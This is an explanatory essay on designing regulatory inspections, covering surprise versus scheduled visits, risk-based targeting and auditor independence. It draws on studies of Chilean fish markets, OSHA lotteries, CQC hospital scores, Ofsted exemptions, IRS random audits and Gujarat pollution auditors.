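All this depends on the traces lasting. If the auditee can remove them with a few weeks of hard work, window dressing becomes worthwhile again and the inspector should go back to surprise visits. A planner could start by listing what an auditee could fix in the two weeks before a visit, which would include dirty kitchens but not skipped instrument checks. Most safety work is maintenance in the sense used here, which favours surprise visits where neglect is dangerous, though usually with a gap after each one.

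### An inspectorate that may not keep to its schedule

The case for surprise rests on the assumption that the inspectorate will carry out its chosen schedule, but a short-staffed inspectorate has a reason to cancel visits. If the threat of inspection is working, the auditee is complying, so the inspector will find nothing and cancelling saves money. An auditee would notice a missed fixed date at once, but nobody outside the inspectorate can tell a cancelled random visit from one that was never scheduled, so the inspectorate could cut back for years unobserved.

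Achim and Knoepfle studied what such an inspectorate can achieve if the auditee reports its own condition. While the auditee reports compliance, it pays nothing and is inspected on a fixed cycle. When it reports a breach, inspections stop, and it pays a one-off fine and then a continuing charge until it complies again. If an inspector catches it in a false report, it pays the highest penalty available. The one-off fine grows as the next inspection approaches, so the auditee gains nothing by hiding a breach and hoping to fix it before the inspector arrives. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly reduces penalties for firms that disclose violations early.

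Achim and Knoepfle prove that an inspector who can't commit to future inspections gains nothing by making visits random. If the inspector misses a scheduled date, the auditee concludes that nobody is watching and stops trying. This gives the inspector a reason to show up, but only because both sides know the date.

An inspector who can commit to surprise visits needs far fewer of them. Suppose compliance costs the auditee £1 million a year, the highest penalty is worth £20 million, and the discount rate is 10%. Shocks arrive once a year on average and leave a hard-working auditee compliant four times out of five. Under the paper's formulas, an inspector on a fixed cycle must visit after every 1.2 years of unbroken compliance. An inspector who can commit to surprise needs only 0.22 visits per year of compliance, or one every four and a half years on average. Part of the difference comes from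 the growing fine, which leaves the auditee worse off even when it reports honestly and so gives it less to lose from being caught lying.

Self-reporting also weakens Varas and colleagues' case for fixed dates. If the reports are truthful, the inspectorate already knows each auditee's condition, and visits serve only to keep the reports truthful.

An inspectorate therefore has reason to find ways to commit to its visits. In German banking supervision, one body schedules the audits and the Bundesbank carries them out, so those who decide on a visit don't bear its cost. An inspectorate with many auditees can promise to visit a fixed share of them each year and publish a list of those it visited, so that anyone can count the visits but no auditee can predict its own. The Environmental Protection Agency's public database covered more than 44,000 inspected facilities in the year to April 2021.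 Achim and Knoepfle doubt that outsourcing the whole task would help, since the contractor would have the same temptation to skip visits.

Their scheme fails if the inspections stop and only the self-reports remain. To save money, the US Federal Aviation Administration had increasingly relied on manufacturers to certify their own aircraft, and by 2018 Boeing certified nearly all of its own work. Two crashes of its 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congressional investigators put much of the blame on "grossly insufficient oversight" by the agency.

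### What happened when researchers varied the schedule

Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and badly overfished species, every September while it breeds. In 2015 the national fisheries service let researchers decide when its inspectors would visit street markets during the ban. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) reports the results.

Chilean fish vendors move between markets in fixed groups, or circuits. The researchers drew lots among 106 circuits and sent inspectors to 83 of them. In 39 circuits, the inspectors followed a regular schedule, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at nine. In the other 44, their visits were hard to predict. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine.

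Inspectors' records would have left out whatever vendors hid from them, so the researchers sent mystery shoppers to try to buy hake. The shoppers made 906 visits to stalls. The table shows the change in the share of stalls selling hake once inspections began, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The comparison is with circuits that had neither inspections nor the publicity campaign that the researchers were testing at the same time.

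| Timetable of inspections | Fresh hake on display | Hake in any form, including hidden or "frozen" |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | −9.2 (6.9) | −6.0 (8.3) |
| Unpredictable | −24.3 (8.6) | −19.2 (9.4) |

Only unpredictable visits have effects that are statistically distinguishable from zero. On the broader measure, their estimated effect is three times that of visits on fixed dates, and the fisheries service's records suggest that they cost only 10% more to run. That would be excellent value, but the standard errors are large, so the true gap between the two timetables could easily be much smaller or larger than the estimated 13 points. There is stronger evidence that unpredictable visits have the larger effect than there is for the size of the difference.

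The vendors' tricks help explain it. Some kept the hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban, and the inspectors tended to accept this claim. Under the predictable timetable, the share of stalls using the "frozen" trick rose from 7% in the first half of September to 10% in the second, even though fish really frozen in August should have been running out by then.

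More frequent visits were also less effective. One visit a week cut sales of hake in any form by an estimated 16 percentage points, and several visits a week by only 7. Hidden hake was about three and a half times as common where visits were both frequent and predictable as under any other timetable. These results do not fit the theory above, in which extra visits can only strengthen the incentive to comply. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak suggest that each visit also taught vendors what inspectors looked for and what they would overlook. If so, having inspectors refuse to accept "frozen" fish might have done as much good as a better timetable.

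The experiment covered one product over one month. *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's revised version of the paper, reaches the same conclusions about predictable and frequent audits, but it is based on the same trial.

American air pollution monitoring provides a much larger test. Many official monitors used to measure the air only one day in six, on dates that the authorities published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou used daily satellite readings to compare monitored and unmonitored days, and found that the air was on average a little under 2% cleaner on monitored days. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on those days, so officials as well as polluters may have been responding to the schedule. The effect is far smaller than the one in Chile, probably because much pollution comes from drivers and households who don't know the schedule.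 But it biases the official record in the same direction everywhere, and collecting more data on the same days would not remove the bias.

Matthew Makofske also found that food businesses with reason to expect an inspector did better in inspections than those taken by surprise. This comparison has to account for inspectors getting tired. A restaurant that is warned by seeing the inspector next door is also inspected later in the day, when inspectors cite fewer violations anyway, as Ibanez and Toffel found.

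Burnat and Davidson compared disclosed and private audit schedules in a 2026 simulation. A simulation is cheaper than a field trial, but its results depend on how the researchers assume auditees will respond.

### Announced visits and the usual compromise

Announced visits still have practical advantages. An auditor who turns up without warning may find the safety manager on holiday, the maintenance records on a contractor's computer and nobody on duty with authority to open the control room. With notice, the auditee can gather its documents and free the right people for interviews, so a small team can get through much more in a day. Some tests also require the site to shut down equipment or put protective measures in place first. American workplace safety rules generally forbid advance notice but allow it for inspections that need special preparation.

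The inspectorate can compare the time lost on unannounced visits with the time saved by needing fewer of them. In the example with q = 0.5, one random visit replaces 1.44 fixed ones, so the random schedule uses less staff time until an unannounced visit takes 44% more staff time than an announced one. If an announced inspection takes 20 staff-days and an unannounced one takes 22, the fixed schedule uses about 29 staff-days per site a year and the random schedule uses 22. With q = 0.8 the margin is only 12%, which a few wasted mornings would exceed.

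The inspectorate can avoid most of the difficulty by deciding separately for each kind of evidence whether to give notice. It can ask for policies, training records and accounts by a published date, because the auditee needs time to find them and an auditor can check them against other records. It can leave the site visit unannounced, because what inspectors see on the first morning is the best evidence of an ordinary day. The Pentonville inspection did something similar within a single visit, since only its start was a surprise and the team read the records in the second week.

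Keeping the timing of inspections secret takes some effort. In Chile, 4% of vendors in uninspected markets within ten kilometres of an inspected one were hiding or "freezing" hake, while shoppers found no vendor doing so in uninspected markets further away. Vendors near the inspected markets had evidently heard about the inspections. An inspectorate that visits every site in a town in the same week therefore surprises only the first site.

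The audit program also has to reconcile random visits with a duty to reach every site. Suppose it covers 120 sites, makes 40 visits a year, and never revisits a site within twelve months. After that, each site enters a monthly draw with about a 4.2% chance of being picked. The average gap between visits is three years, the same as on a fixed cycle, but 13% of sites would still be waiting five years after their last visit.

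A rule that no site waits longer than five years, like the prison inspectorate's, would cover those sites but make some visits predictable. To stay within 40 visits a year, the inspectorate must lower the monthly chance of a random visit to about 3.4%, and about a fifth of its visits will then fall at the deadline, when the auditee can expect them. The deadline is worth having if slow, hidden deterioration could do serious harm. If the main worry is conduct that an auditee can change overnight, those visits would be more useful if they were made at random.

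| Condition | Choice it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The auditee can put problems right, or hide them, within days | Surprise | Knowing the date makes window dressing cheap. |
| Problems build up slowly and leave lasting traces | Fixed dates, or surprise after a long gap | Preparation hides little, and visits close together find little that is new. |
| Neglect could cause a disaster before a distant visit | Surprise, with a gap after each visit | Only the chance of an early visit deters. |
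| The work aims at a discovery or a finished product | Fixed dates | An auditee who shirks will still be there on the day. |
| Visits are cheap, and people outside will act on the findings | Fixed dates | Frequent reviews inform the public and already give enough incentive. |
| Visits are expensive compared with the value of the information | Surprise | Fewer visits sustain the same effort. |
| Nobody outside can check that the inspectorate carries out its visits | Fixed dates, with self-reporting | The auditee notices a missed date. |
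| The inspectorate publishes its visits, or another body sets the schedule | Surprise | Outsiders can see that the threat is real. |
| The inspection depends on particular staff, documents or a shutdown | Announced date for that part | Lost time could outweigh the saving in visits. |

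## Choosing whom to inspect first

The schedules considered so far treat all sites alike, but most inspectorates would visit a foundry with 20 injuries a year more often than a stationery shop with none. How well this risk-based triage works depends on what the inspectorate knows about sites it hasn't visited, and on whether it is looking for broken rules, injuries, or injuries that a visit could prevent.

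### From injury records to a list of visits

From 1999 to 2014 OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, ran a programme called Site-Specific Targeting to pick out dangerous workplaces. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) uses the programme to study how a regulator should choose its targets, and describes the programme's steps in an appendix.

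Triage starts with indicators, which are facts an inspectorate can collect about every site without going there. Each year OSHA asked between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries for their injury totals from the year before. It used the answers to calculate each workplace's rate of injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer, per 100 full-time workers. It put the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates on a primary list and about 7,000 with the next highest on a secondary list. Workplaces on the primary list averaged 12.8 such injuries per 100 workers, compared with 2.3 across all private employers.

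Many of OSHA's 81 area offices could not visit every local workplace on the primary list, so each office entered the number it could inspect and software drew that many at random. An office that finished early made another draw, and it started on the secondary list only after attempting every site on the primary one. OSHA updated the lists each year with new injury figures and left out workplaces that had recently had a full inspection.

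The figures were about two years old by the time inspectors used them. They also came from employers, who could lower their scores by recording fewer injuries. OSHA checked a random sample of the returns against employers' own logs and fined those that had misreported. Johnson and colleagues looked for a cluster of workplaces reporting rates just below the cut-offs, which would suggest cheating, and found none. Cheating would have been difficult anyway, because the cut-offs usually changed from year to year. OSHA's current rules deal with the problem more directly. According to J. J. Keller's *OSHA updates Site-Specific Targeting program* (2025), OSHA may select a workplace because its injury rate is markedly below its industry's average, or because it submitted no figures.

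A ranking also compares only the sites on the same list. Blanc (2016), in *From chasing violations to managing risks*, describes how this caused a problem in Britain, where HSE and local councils each ranked the workplaces they were responsible for. A government review in 2008 found that the sites at the top of the councils' rankings tended to be less dangerous than those at the bottom of HSE's. Councils were therefore inspecting fairly safe premises intensively while more dangerous ones under HSE got few visits or none. Officials called this the "twin peaks" problem, and even perfect rankings within each list would not have solved it.

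### What a score gains and what random visits add

Suppose an inspectorate oversees 1,000 sites, of which 100 are seriously deficient, and can make 200 visits a year. If it picks sites at random, it will find about 20 of the deficient ones. Suppose it also scores each site for risk, and the 200 highest-scoring sites include 50 of the deficient ones, spread evenly from first place to 200th. Visiting those 200 instead would find two and a half times as many deficient sites.

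The other 50 deficient sites are among the 800 that nobody visits. The inspectorate cannot know this, because its records would be the same whether 0 or 300 of those 800 sites were deficient.

Now suppose it visits the top 160 and draws its other 40 visits at random from the remaining 840 sites. The top 160 contain 40 deficient sites, which leaves 60 among the 840, or about 7%. The random visits should find about three of them.

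| How the 200 visits are chosen | Deficient sites found | Known about the sites with lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | about 20 | A rough rate for all 1,000 sites |
| The 200 highest scores | 50 | Nothing |
| The 160 highest scores, plus 40 at random from the rest | about 43 | About 7% deficient, with a standard error of about 4 points |

The inspectorate finds about seven fewer deficient sites but gets an estimate of the deficiency rate among the 840 sites it would otherwise know little about. One year's estimate is rough, with a standard error of √(0.071 × 0.929 ÷ 40), or about four percentage points. If inspectors find three deficient sites in the 40 visits, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 20%. There is also a 5% chance that they find none. After five years and 200 random visits, the standard error is below two points, provided the rate hasn't changed.

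Random visits also show whether the score predicts deficiencies. Here a quarter of the high-scoring sites are deficient, compared with 7% of the rest, so the score is useful. If the random visits had also found a quarter deficient, choosing sites by score would be no better than choosing them at random, and an inspectorate that visited only the highest-scoring sites could not discover this.

The number of finds lost to random visits depends on which visits they replace. In this example, the sites ranked 161st to 200th include ten deficient ones. If the score were better at putting the worst sites first, those 40 ranks might include only four, and replacing those visits with random ones would find only one or two fewer deficient sites.

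### Violations, harm and preventable harm

The example treats all deficient sites as equal, whether they lack a safety notice or a machine guard. An inspectorate could instead rank sites by how much harm it expects at each one, or by how much of that harm a visit would prevent. These three invented sites show how the rankings differ.

| Site | Chance of finding a violation | Serious injuries expected in five years without a visit | Share a visit would prevent | Injuries prevented |
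|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 90% | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| Foundry | 60% | 20 | 2% | 0.4 |
| Warehouse | 40% | 10 | 15% | 1.5 |

Suppose an inspectorate can visit a bakery, a foundry or a warehouse, but only one of them. The visit would do the most good at the warehouse, where the managers have never thought about how forklifts and pedestrians share the floor. The inspectorate would choose the bakery if it wanted to find a violation, because the bakery's paperwork is always out of date. It would choose the foundry if it ranked sites by expected injuries, but the foundry's managers have already done most of what an inspector would tell them to do, and the remaining danger comes from working with molten metal.

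OSHA's injury rates were a poor guide to violations. In *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (The Regulatory Review, 2013), a University of Pennsylvania researcher argued that choosing targets by injury rate alone sent inspectors to many firms that only looked dangerous and missed grave dangers elsewhere. A high rate may reflect honest record-keeping or one unlucky year rather than violations.

Managers can immediately measure success at finding violations by the share of visits in which inspectors find one. Harm takes longer to measure, and prevented harm cannot be measured directly, because nobody can observe the same warehouse both with and without a visit. An inspectorate can estimate it only by comparing sites it visited with similar sites it did not, and the comparison is fair only if something other than risk decided which sites were visited.

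### What the OSHA lotteries found

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that inspectors had visited after random selection with 409 similar workplaces they had not visited. Injury rates fell 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell 26%. The study found no loss of jobs or sales.

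The inspected workplaces were chosen at random, but the researchers did not have the list they were chosen from. They therefore built a non-random comparison group by matching each inspected workplace with an uninspected firm in the same industry and region. The US Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rated the study's causal evidence as moderate for this reason.

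The lotteries in OSHA's area offices allowed a better test because OSHA kept the lists. Johnson and colleagues studied 16,141 cases from 2001 to 2010, counting a workplace once for each year it was listed. The software had assigned 6,977 of these cases to inspection. Over the year of the list and the next four, the assigned workplaces had 3.5% fewer injuries serious enough to cause time off work than the others (standard error 1.7 points). The reduction was 4.0% when the researchers left out employers that OSHA had cited for bad record-keeping, so changes in reporting probably don't explain the result.

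The 3.5% is the effect of assigning a workplace to inspection, which understates the effect of inspecting it. Four years after the list year, inspectors had visited 78% of the assigned workplaces and 28% of the others. Johnson and colleagues estimate that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years.

Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the trial, gives a more cautious estimate from the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance: a 4% reduction in injuries at the workplaces actually inspected, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The 4% is probably too low because it doesn't account for later visits to the comparison group. On either estimate, the inspections were good value. The researchers put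 the full social cost of a serious injury at about $53,500, so preventing 0.8 of them saved about $43,000, while an inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. This comparison excludes the employers' own spending on safety.

Johnson and colleagues then estimated how many serious injuries OSHA could have prevented by making the same number of visits to different workplaces. They trained one statistical model to predict how many serious injuries each workplace would have without an inspection, and another to predict how many a visit would prevent. The models used several years of injury records, along with hours worked, industry, location and past inspections. Sending inspectors where the second model predicted they would prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many as OSHA's own method did. Sending them where the first model predicted the most injuries would have averted nearly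 as many.

The two methods do almost equally well partly because a workplace with many injuries has many to prevent. If every visit reduced injuries by 9%, ranking by expected injuries and ranking by prevented injuries would produce the same list. Ranking by injury rate, as OSHA did, could produce a very different one. OSHA would have ranked a 50-person workshop with 12 injuries per 100 workers a year above a 1,000-person plant with eight per 100. The workshop has six injuries a year and the plant has 80, so a 9% cut would prevent about half an injury at the workshop and about seven at the plant.

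This is not enough reason to inspect the plant first, because each worker in the workshop is in more danger. An inspectorate that ranks employers by number of injuries will shift its visits towards large ones, and it should tell workers at small employers about this decision.

The researchers also checked whether OSHA could have used such models at the time. They trained them on the lists for 2001 to 2006 and applied them to the lists for 2007 to 2010. Among the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, assignment to inspection prevented an estimated 0.97 serious injuries a year. Among those with the largest predicted benefit from inspection, it prevented an estimated 0.66. Both estimates have standard errors of about 0.29, so the data don't show which method is better. But predicting injuries is much easier to set up, because it needs only past records from uninspected workplaces, while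 predicting the benefit of an inspection needs a previous experiment with random inspections.

*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) acknowledges concerns about fairness and about models whose workings are hard to see. An employer can understand and dispute a score based on last year's injury rate more easily than one that combines 30 variables. A simpler improvement would be to average each workplace's injuries over several years, which reduces the effect of chance, and multiply by its size. Before adopting the full model, an inspectorate could test whether it does much better than this simpler method.

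### What experienced inspectors add

Inspectors know things that are not in any database, such as which factory owners routinely make excuses, but relying on their personal judgement also leaves room for favouritism. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when some visits no longer depend on that judgement. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, which had far too few inspectors for its industrial plants and mostly decided for itself where to send them.

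J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary from a research network that runs field experiments, describes the experiment's design. The researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants to receive extra inspections. Each of the 481 got one guaranteed visit at the start of the year and a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, averaging about three visits a year. The regulator could not choose which of these plants got the extra visits. The other 479 plants continued under the old arrangements.

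The plants given extra random inspections were inspected more than twice as often as the comparison plants, but their compliance improved only slightly. The random visits also found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. Duflo and colleagues suspected that the extra visits had gone to the wrong plants, and they modeled how the regulator picked its targets. They found that the regulator concentrated heavily on plants it believed to be dirty. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In the model's simulations, visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

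The threefold figure depends on the model, because the experiment never directly compared equal numbers of chosen and random visits. The weak effect of doubling inspections, however, is an experimental result, and it is a reason to decide where visits will go before spending a larger budget on them. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so its choices could have been better still. The random visits were also valuable because, without them, the researchers would have had little basis for judging the inspectors' own choices.

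### A score that did not predict the ratings

England's health and care regulator, CQC, relied more on statistics. Its Intelligent Monitoring system combined many indicators into a risk score for each NHS hospital trust, the body that runs one or more public hospitals. CQC used the scores to decide which trusts to inspect first. Alex Griffiths and colleagues at King's College London compared the scores with inspectors' later ratings and found that the scores could not predict the ratings. Griffiths and Leaver (2017) likewise conclude that CQC's statistical tools had failed to identify poor-quality providers.

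This can happen for several reasons. A trust may run three hospitals and dozens of wards, so an average for the whole trust can hide one dangerous maternity unit. Combining many weak indicators can also obscure the few that matter. The ratings themselves may be unreliable, since two teams of inspectors may rate the same hospital differently, and no score can predict the part of a rating that depends on who visited. Griffiths and colleagues' result could come from a bad score or unreliable ratings, but either would be a reason not to use the score to skip visits.

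Griffiths and Leaver looked for a better indicator in patient feedback. LSE's *Predicting inspection outcomes* reports that service users could collectively identify poor care, even in hospitals. Their comments arrive continuously from people who have been on the ward. But a hospital could encourage its satisfied patients to write, and patients who are very ill or confused may never write. An inspectorate that relies on comments should therefore check from time to time which patients are not commenting.

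CQC replaced the system with a new tool, Insight. King's College London's *Improving big data to identify failing hospitals* quotes CQC's explanation to a parliamentary committee that it had looked for the indicators most strongly related to its ratings and used what it learned to build the tool. This is a sensible repair, but it makes Insight good at predicting what inspectors already notice, so it will miss any kind of problem that they consistently miss. Insight also needs testing on ratings that were not used to build it, because among hundreds of indicators a few will match past ratings by chance.

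CQC now has separate risk models for adult social care, general practice, independent health care, and urgent and emergency care. It says the models produce about 46,000 updated scores a month, and that inspectors can override a score when they have local knowledge. Overriding is reasonable in light of the Gujarat results. With little extra work, CQC could record each override and compare what inspectors found with what the score had predicted. Within a year or two, it would know whether to trust inspectors or scores for each type of service. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, has asked whether the government's plan for an AI early-warning system risks repeating Intelligent Monitoring. Testing the new system against random visits before using it to direct inspections would help answer that.

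### Schools that inspectors stopped visiting

The most drastic form of triage is to stop routine visits to low-risk sites. From 2012 to 2020, mainstream schools in England with Ofsted's top grade, "outstanding", were exempt from routine inspection. Ofsted still reviewed their exam results and other data, and could visit if the data or a complaint raised concerns. By August 2017, according to the National Audit Office, 1,620 schools, mostly outstanding ones, had gone at least six years without an inspection, including 296 that had gone at least ten.

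The government ended the exemption in November 2020, and regular visits resumed in 2021 after a pandemic delay. Ofsted reported the results for the first school year in *A return to inspection* (2022). Of 370 formerly exempt schools that received a full graded inspection, only 17% kept the top grade. 62% fell one grade to "good", 17% fell to "requires improvement" and 4% fell to "inadequate", the lowest grade.

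The figure of five in six probably exaggerates the decline among exempt schools as a whole. Ofsted started with the schools that had waited longest, on average about 13 years, and a school has more time to change in 13 years than in six. Some schools may also have lost the grade because the standard changed when Ofsted introduced a new inspection framework in 2019.

Some schools would have lost the grade even if neither they nor the standard had changed. Suppose 20 of 100 schools deserve the top grade, and inspectors give it to 17 of them and, by mistake, to eight of the other 80. If they reinspect those 25 schools, none of which has changed, and make mistakes at the same rate, they will confirm about 14 of the 17 deserving schools and perhaps one of the other eight. About 39% of the 25 will lose the top grade. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects any group that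 an inspectorate selects for its good results.

These explanations could account for much of the fall from "outstanding" to "good". They are less convincing for the 21% of schools that fell at least two grades, since inspectors rarely make mistakes that large. It is harder to tell whether the exemption caused the decline, because Ofsted had not kept inspecting a similar group of outstanding schools. Special schools and state nursery schools were never exempt, but they differ from other schools in too many ways to be a good comparison. The results do show that parents could learn little from a decade-old top grade about the school their child would attend.

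Ofsted could have found out much sooner that the exemption was too generous. If it had visited 100 randomly chosen exempt schools each year and a fifth of them had been below "good", the standard error would have been four percentage points, which is small enough to have revealed the problem after one year.

### Learning about sites that nobody inspects

Ofsted's exemption is an extreme case of a general weakness of triage. Findings come only from the sites inspectors visit, so if they wrongly give a site low priority early on, they may not collect the findings that would correct the mistake.

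Suppose an inspectorate oversees 500 restaurants and 500 warehouses, and 10% of each are deficient. In the first year it happens to inspect 150 restaurants and 50 warehouses, and it finds 15 deficient restaurants and five deficient warehouses. Someone who looks only at the number of findings will conclude that restaurants are three times as bad and split the inspections the same way the next year. The inspectors will then find about three times as many deficient restaurants as warehouses again, which will appear to confirm the conclusion.

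Dividing the findings by the number of visits corrects this mistake, because the rate is 10% in both groups. It doesn't help if the inspectorate has stopped visiting warehouses altogether. When an inspectorate concentrates on poor performers, as England's Environment Agency does, inspectors visit only the worst-looking sites in each group. Dividing by visits then fails too, because the high rate of findings partly reflects how inspectors chose the sites.

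The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has dealt with this problem since the 1960s by auditing some tax returns at random. It picks most returns for audit because something in them looks suspicious. But it also draws a random sample in which high earners and other groups of interest have a larger, known chance of selection, and examiners check those returns whether or not anything looks wrong. Because the IRS knows each return's chance of selection, it can weight the results to represent all taxpayers. It uses these results to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to fit the formula that scores other returns for audit.

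The random sample is expensive and burdens some honest taxpayers. The IRS cancelled a planned round in the mid-1990s after members of Congress objected to its expense and intrusiveness. The next round covered returns for 2001, so for more than a decade the scoring formula depended on how people had cheated in 1988. In the new round, of about 45,000 returns, the IRS first checked each return against information it already held, so that it could accept some without contacting the taxpayer and ask fewer questions about others.

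Random audits also let outsiders study whom the IRS's choices affect. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues used them in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023) to estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the IRS does not know taxpayers' race. Much of the difference arose among people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers. In the researchers' simulations, choosing audits to find the most unpaid tax would not have led the IRS to audit Black claimants of this credit more often than other claimants, but choosing audits to minimise the number that found nothing tended to. As with the bakery and the warehouse, an agency that rewards its staff for finding any violation will send them to different people than one that wants to recover the most money.

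An inspectorate can manage with far fewer than 45,000 random visits. The 40 in the earlier example are a fifth of its budget, and it could use fewer by combining several years of results. But it has to inspect the sites that are randomly drawn. If managers replace a site because it looks safe or is a long drive away, the estimate depends on their opinion about where the problems are.

### Visiting past violators more often

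Triage can give auditees a reason to comply, as well as help inspectors find problems. The economist Winston Harrington showed how in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988). He set out to explain why most firms in the United States seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, even though regulators seldom inspected them and seldom fined them when an inspection found a violation.

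In Harrington's model, the inspectorate sorts firms into two groups. It rarely visits firms in the ordinary group and penalises them lightly or not at all. A firm caught in violation moves to a watched group, where it faces more visits and higher fines, and can return only after inspectors find it in compliance.

Suppose compliance costs a firm £600 a year, the law limits the fine to £1,000, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. Firms in the ordinary group have a 5% chance of inspection each year and pay no fine for a first violation. Firms in the watched group have a 30% chance of inspection each year and pay the full fine for a violation. A watched firm that passes an inspection has a 50% chance of returning to the ordinary group.

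A watched firm that spends £600 to comply avoids an expected fine of only £300. But it also gets a 15% chance of returning next year to the ordinary group, where it can stop spending the £600 and run little risk. Returning is worth about £2,200 to the firm, so that chance is worth about £300 now. The two benefits add up to £600, just enough to make compliance worthwhile. Harrington called this effect enforcement leverage.

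With 1,000 such firms, about 250 will be in the watched group at any time, all complying, and the inspectorate will make about 113 visits a year. If it spread those visits evenly, each firm would face an expected fine of about £113 and none would comply. If it instead chose a fixed group of firms and visited each with a 60% chance every year, 113 visits would keep only 188 firms in compliance. The prospect of leaving the watched group therefore increases the number of complying firms by a third with the same staff.

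The other 750 firms break the rules until someone catches them. That may be tolerable for minor pollution, where the total matters more than who causes it, but not for a chemical plant where a single failure could kill people. The model also assumes that a firm can start and stop complying each year, which fits keeping a fire exit clear better than installing a sprinkler system. Firms enter the watched group only after a visit, so an inspectorate that rarely visits the ordinary group will be slow to identify the firms that should be in the watched group.

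Jeremy Clark, Lana Friesen and Andrew Muller tested Harrington's scheme in a 2004 laboratory experiment in which participants decided whether to comply. Random auditing produced the most compliance but needed the most inspections. An alternative scheme designed by Friesen needed the fewest inspections, and Harrington's came between the two on both measures. An inspectorate with enough staff to deter everyone would therefore have little use for a watched group, but few inspectorates have that many staff.

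OSHA's programme did almost the opposite. A full inspection took a workplace off the target list for at least two years, even if inspectors had found serious violations. The programme also provides a test of whether a higher risk of inspection changes behaviour by itself. A workplace with an injury rate just above the primary cut-off was 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected that year or the next than one just below it. Among workplaces that OSHA had not selected for inspection, Johnson and colleagues found no difference in injuries the following year between those above the cut-off and those below it.

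This result is only weak evidence against Harrington, because OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so managers had no reason to act on a risk they didn't know about. An inspectorate that wants its watched group to behave differently has to tell those firms that they are in the group and how to leave it, though it can still keep inspection dates secret.

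## Keeping auditors independent of those they audit

A government with too few inspectors can require companies to hire outside auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat, whose pollution regulator had too few inspectors for the roughly 20,000 plants it oversees, has done so since 1996. The state's High Court thought inspections were failing to enforce pollution standards, so it required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The plants paid for the audits, which gave the state thousands of extra pollution readings.

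The plants also chose the auditors and could replace them, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. Suppose an auditor has 15 equally profitable clients, and one of them is breaking the rules and will dismiss anyone who reports it. The auditor will keep 14 clients if it reports the violation, or all 15 if it files a false report, unless the regulator discovers the false report and withdraws the auditor's licence, which leaves it with none. If the chance of that is p, an honest report keeps more clients on average when 14 > 15(1 − p), which requires p to be above 1/15, or about 7%.

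To reach even that low level, a regulator that withdraws the licence in only one of every four cases it discovers would have to discover more than a quarter of all false reports. If a single client provides a third of the auditor's profit, p has to be above a third. But if the client can't dismiss the auditor, the auditor loses nothing by reporting honestly, and even a small risk of discovery is enough to make honesty the better choice.

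### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tests what happens when plants no longer choose and pay their auditors.

The regulator thought audit reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality, even though the existing rules for auditors looked strict. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, had to renew its certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the full work at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

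The sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were eligible for this kind of audit, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system covering the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
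- Engineering colleges that did not compete for these clients returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

In the last season of audits, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. Some of the largest discrepancies were in readings of particles from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported that 93% of the old-system plants met the limit, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Auditors who made up readings evidently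 chose ones that were low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

The next table covers all the pollutants together. The percentages come from adding up the study's regression estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Excess in the auditors' figures | 29 points | 5 points |

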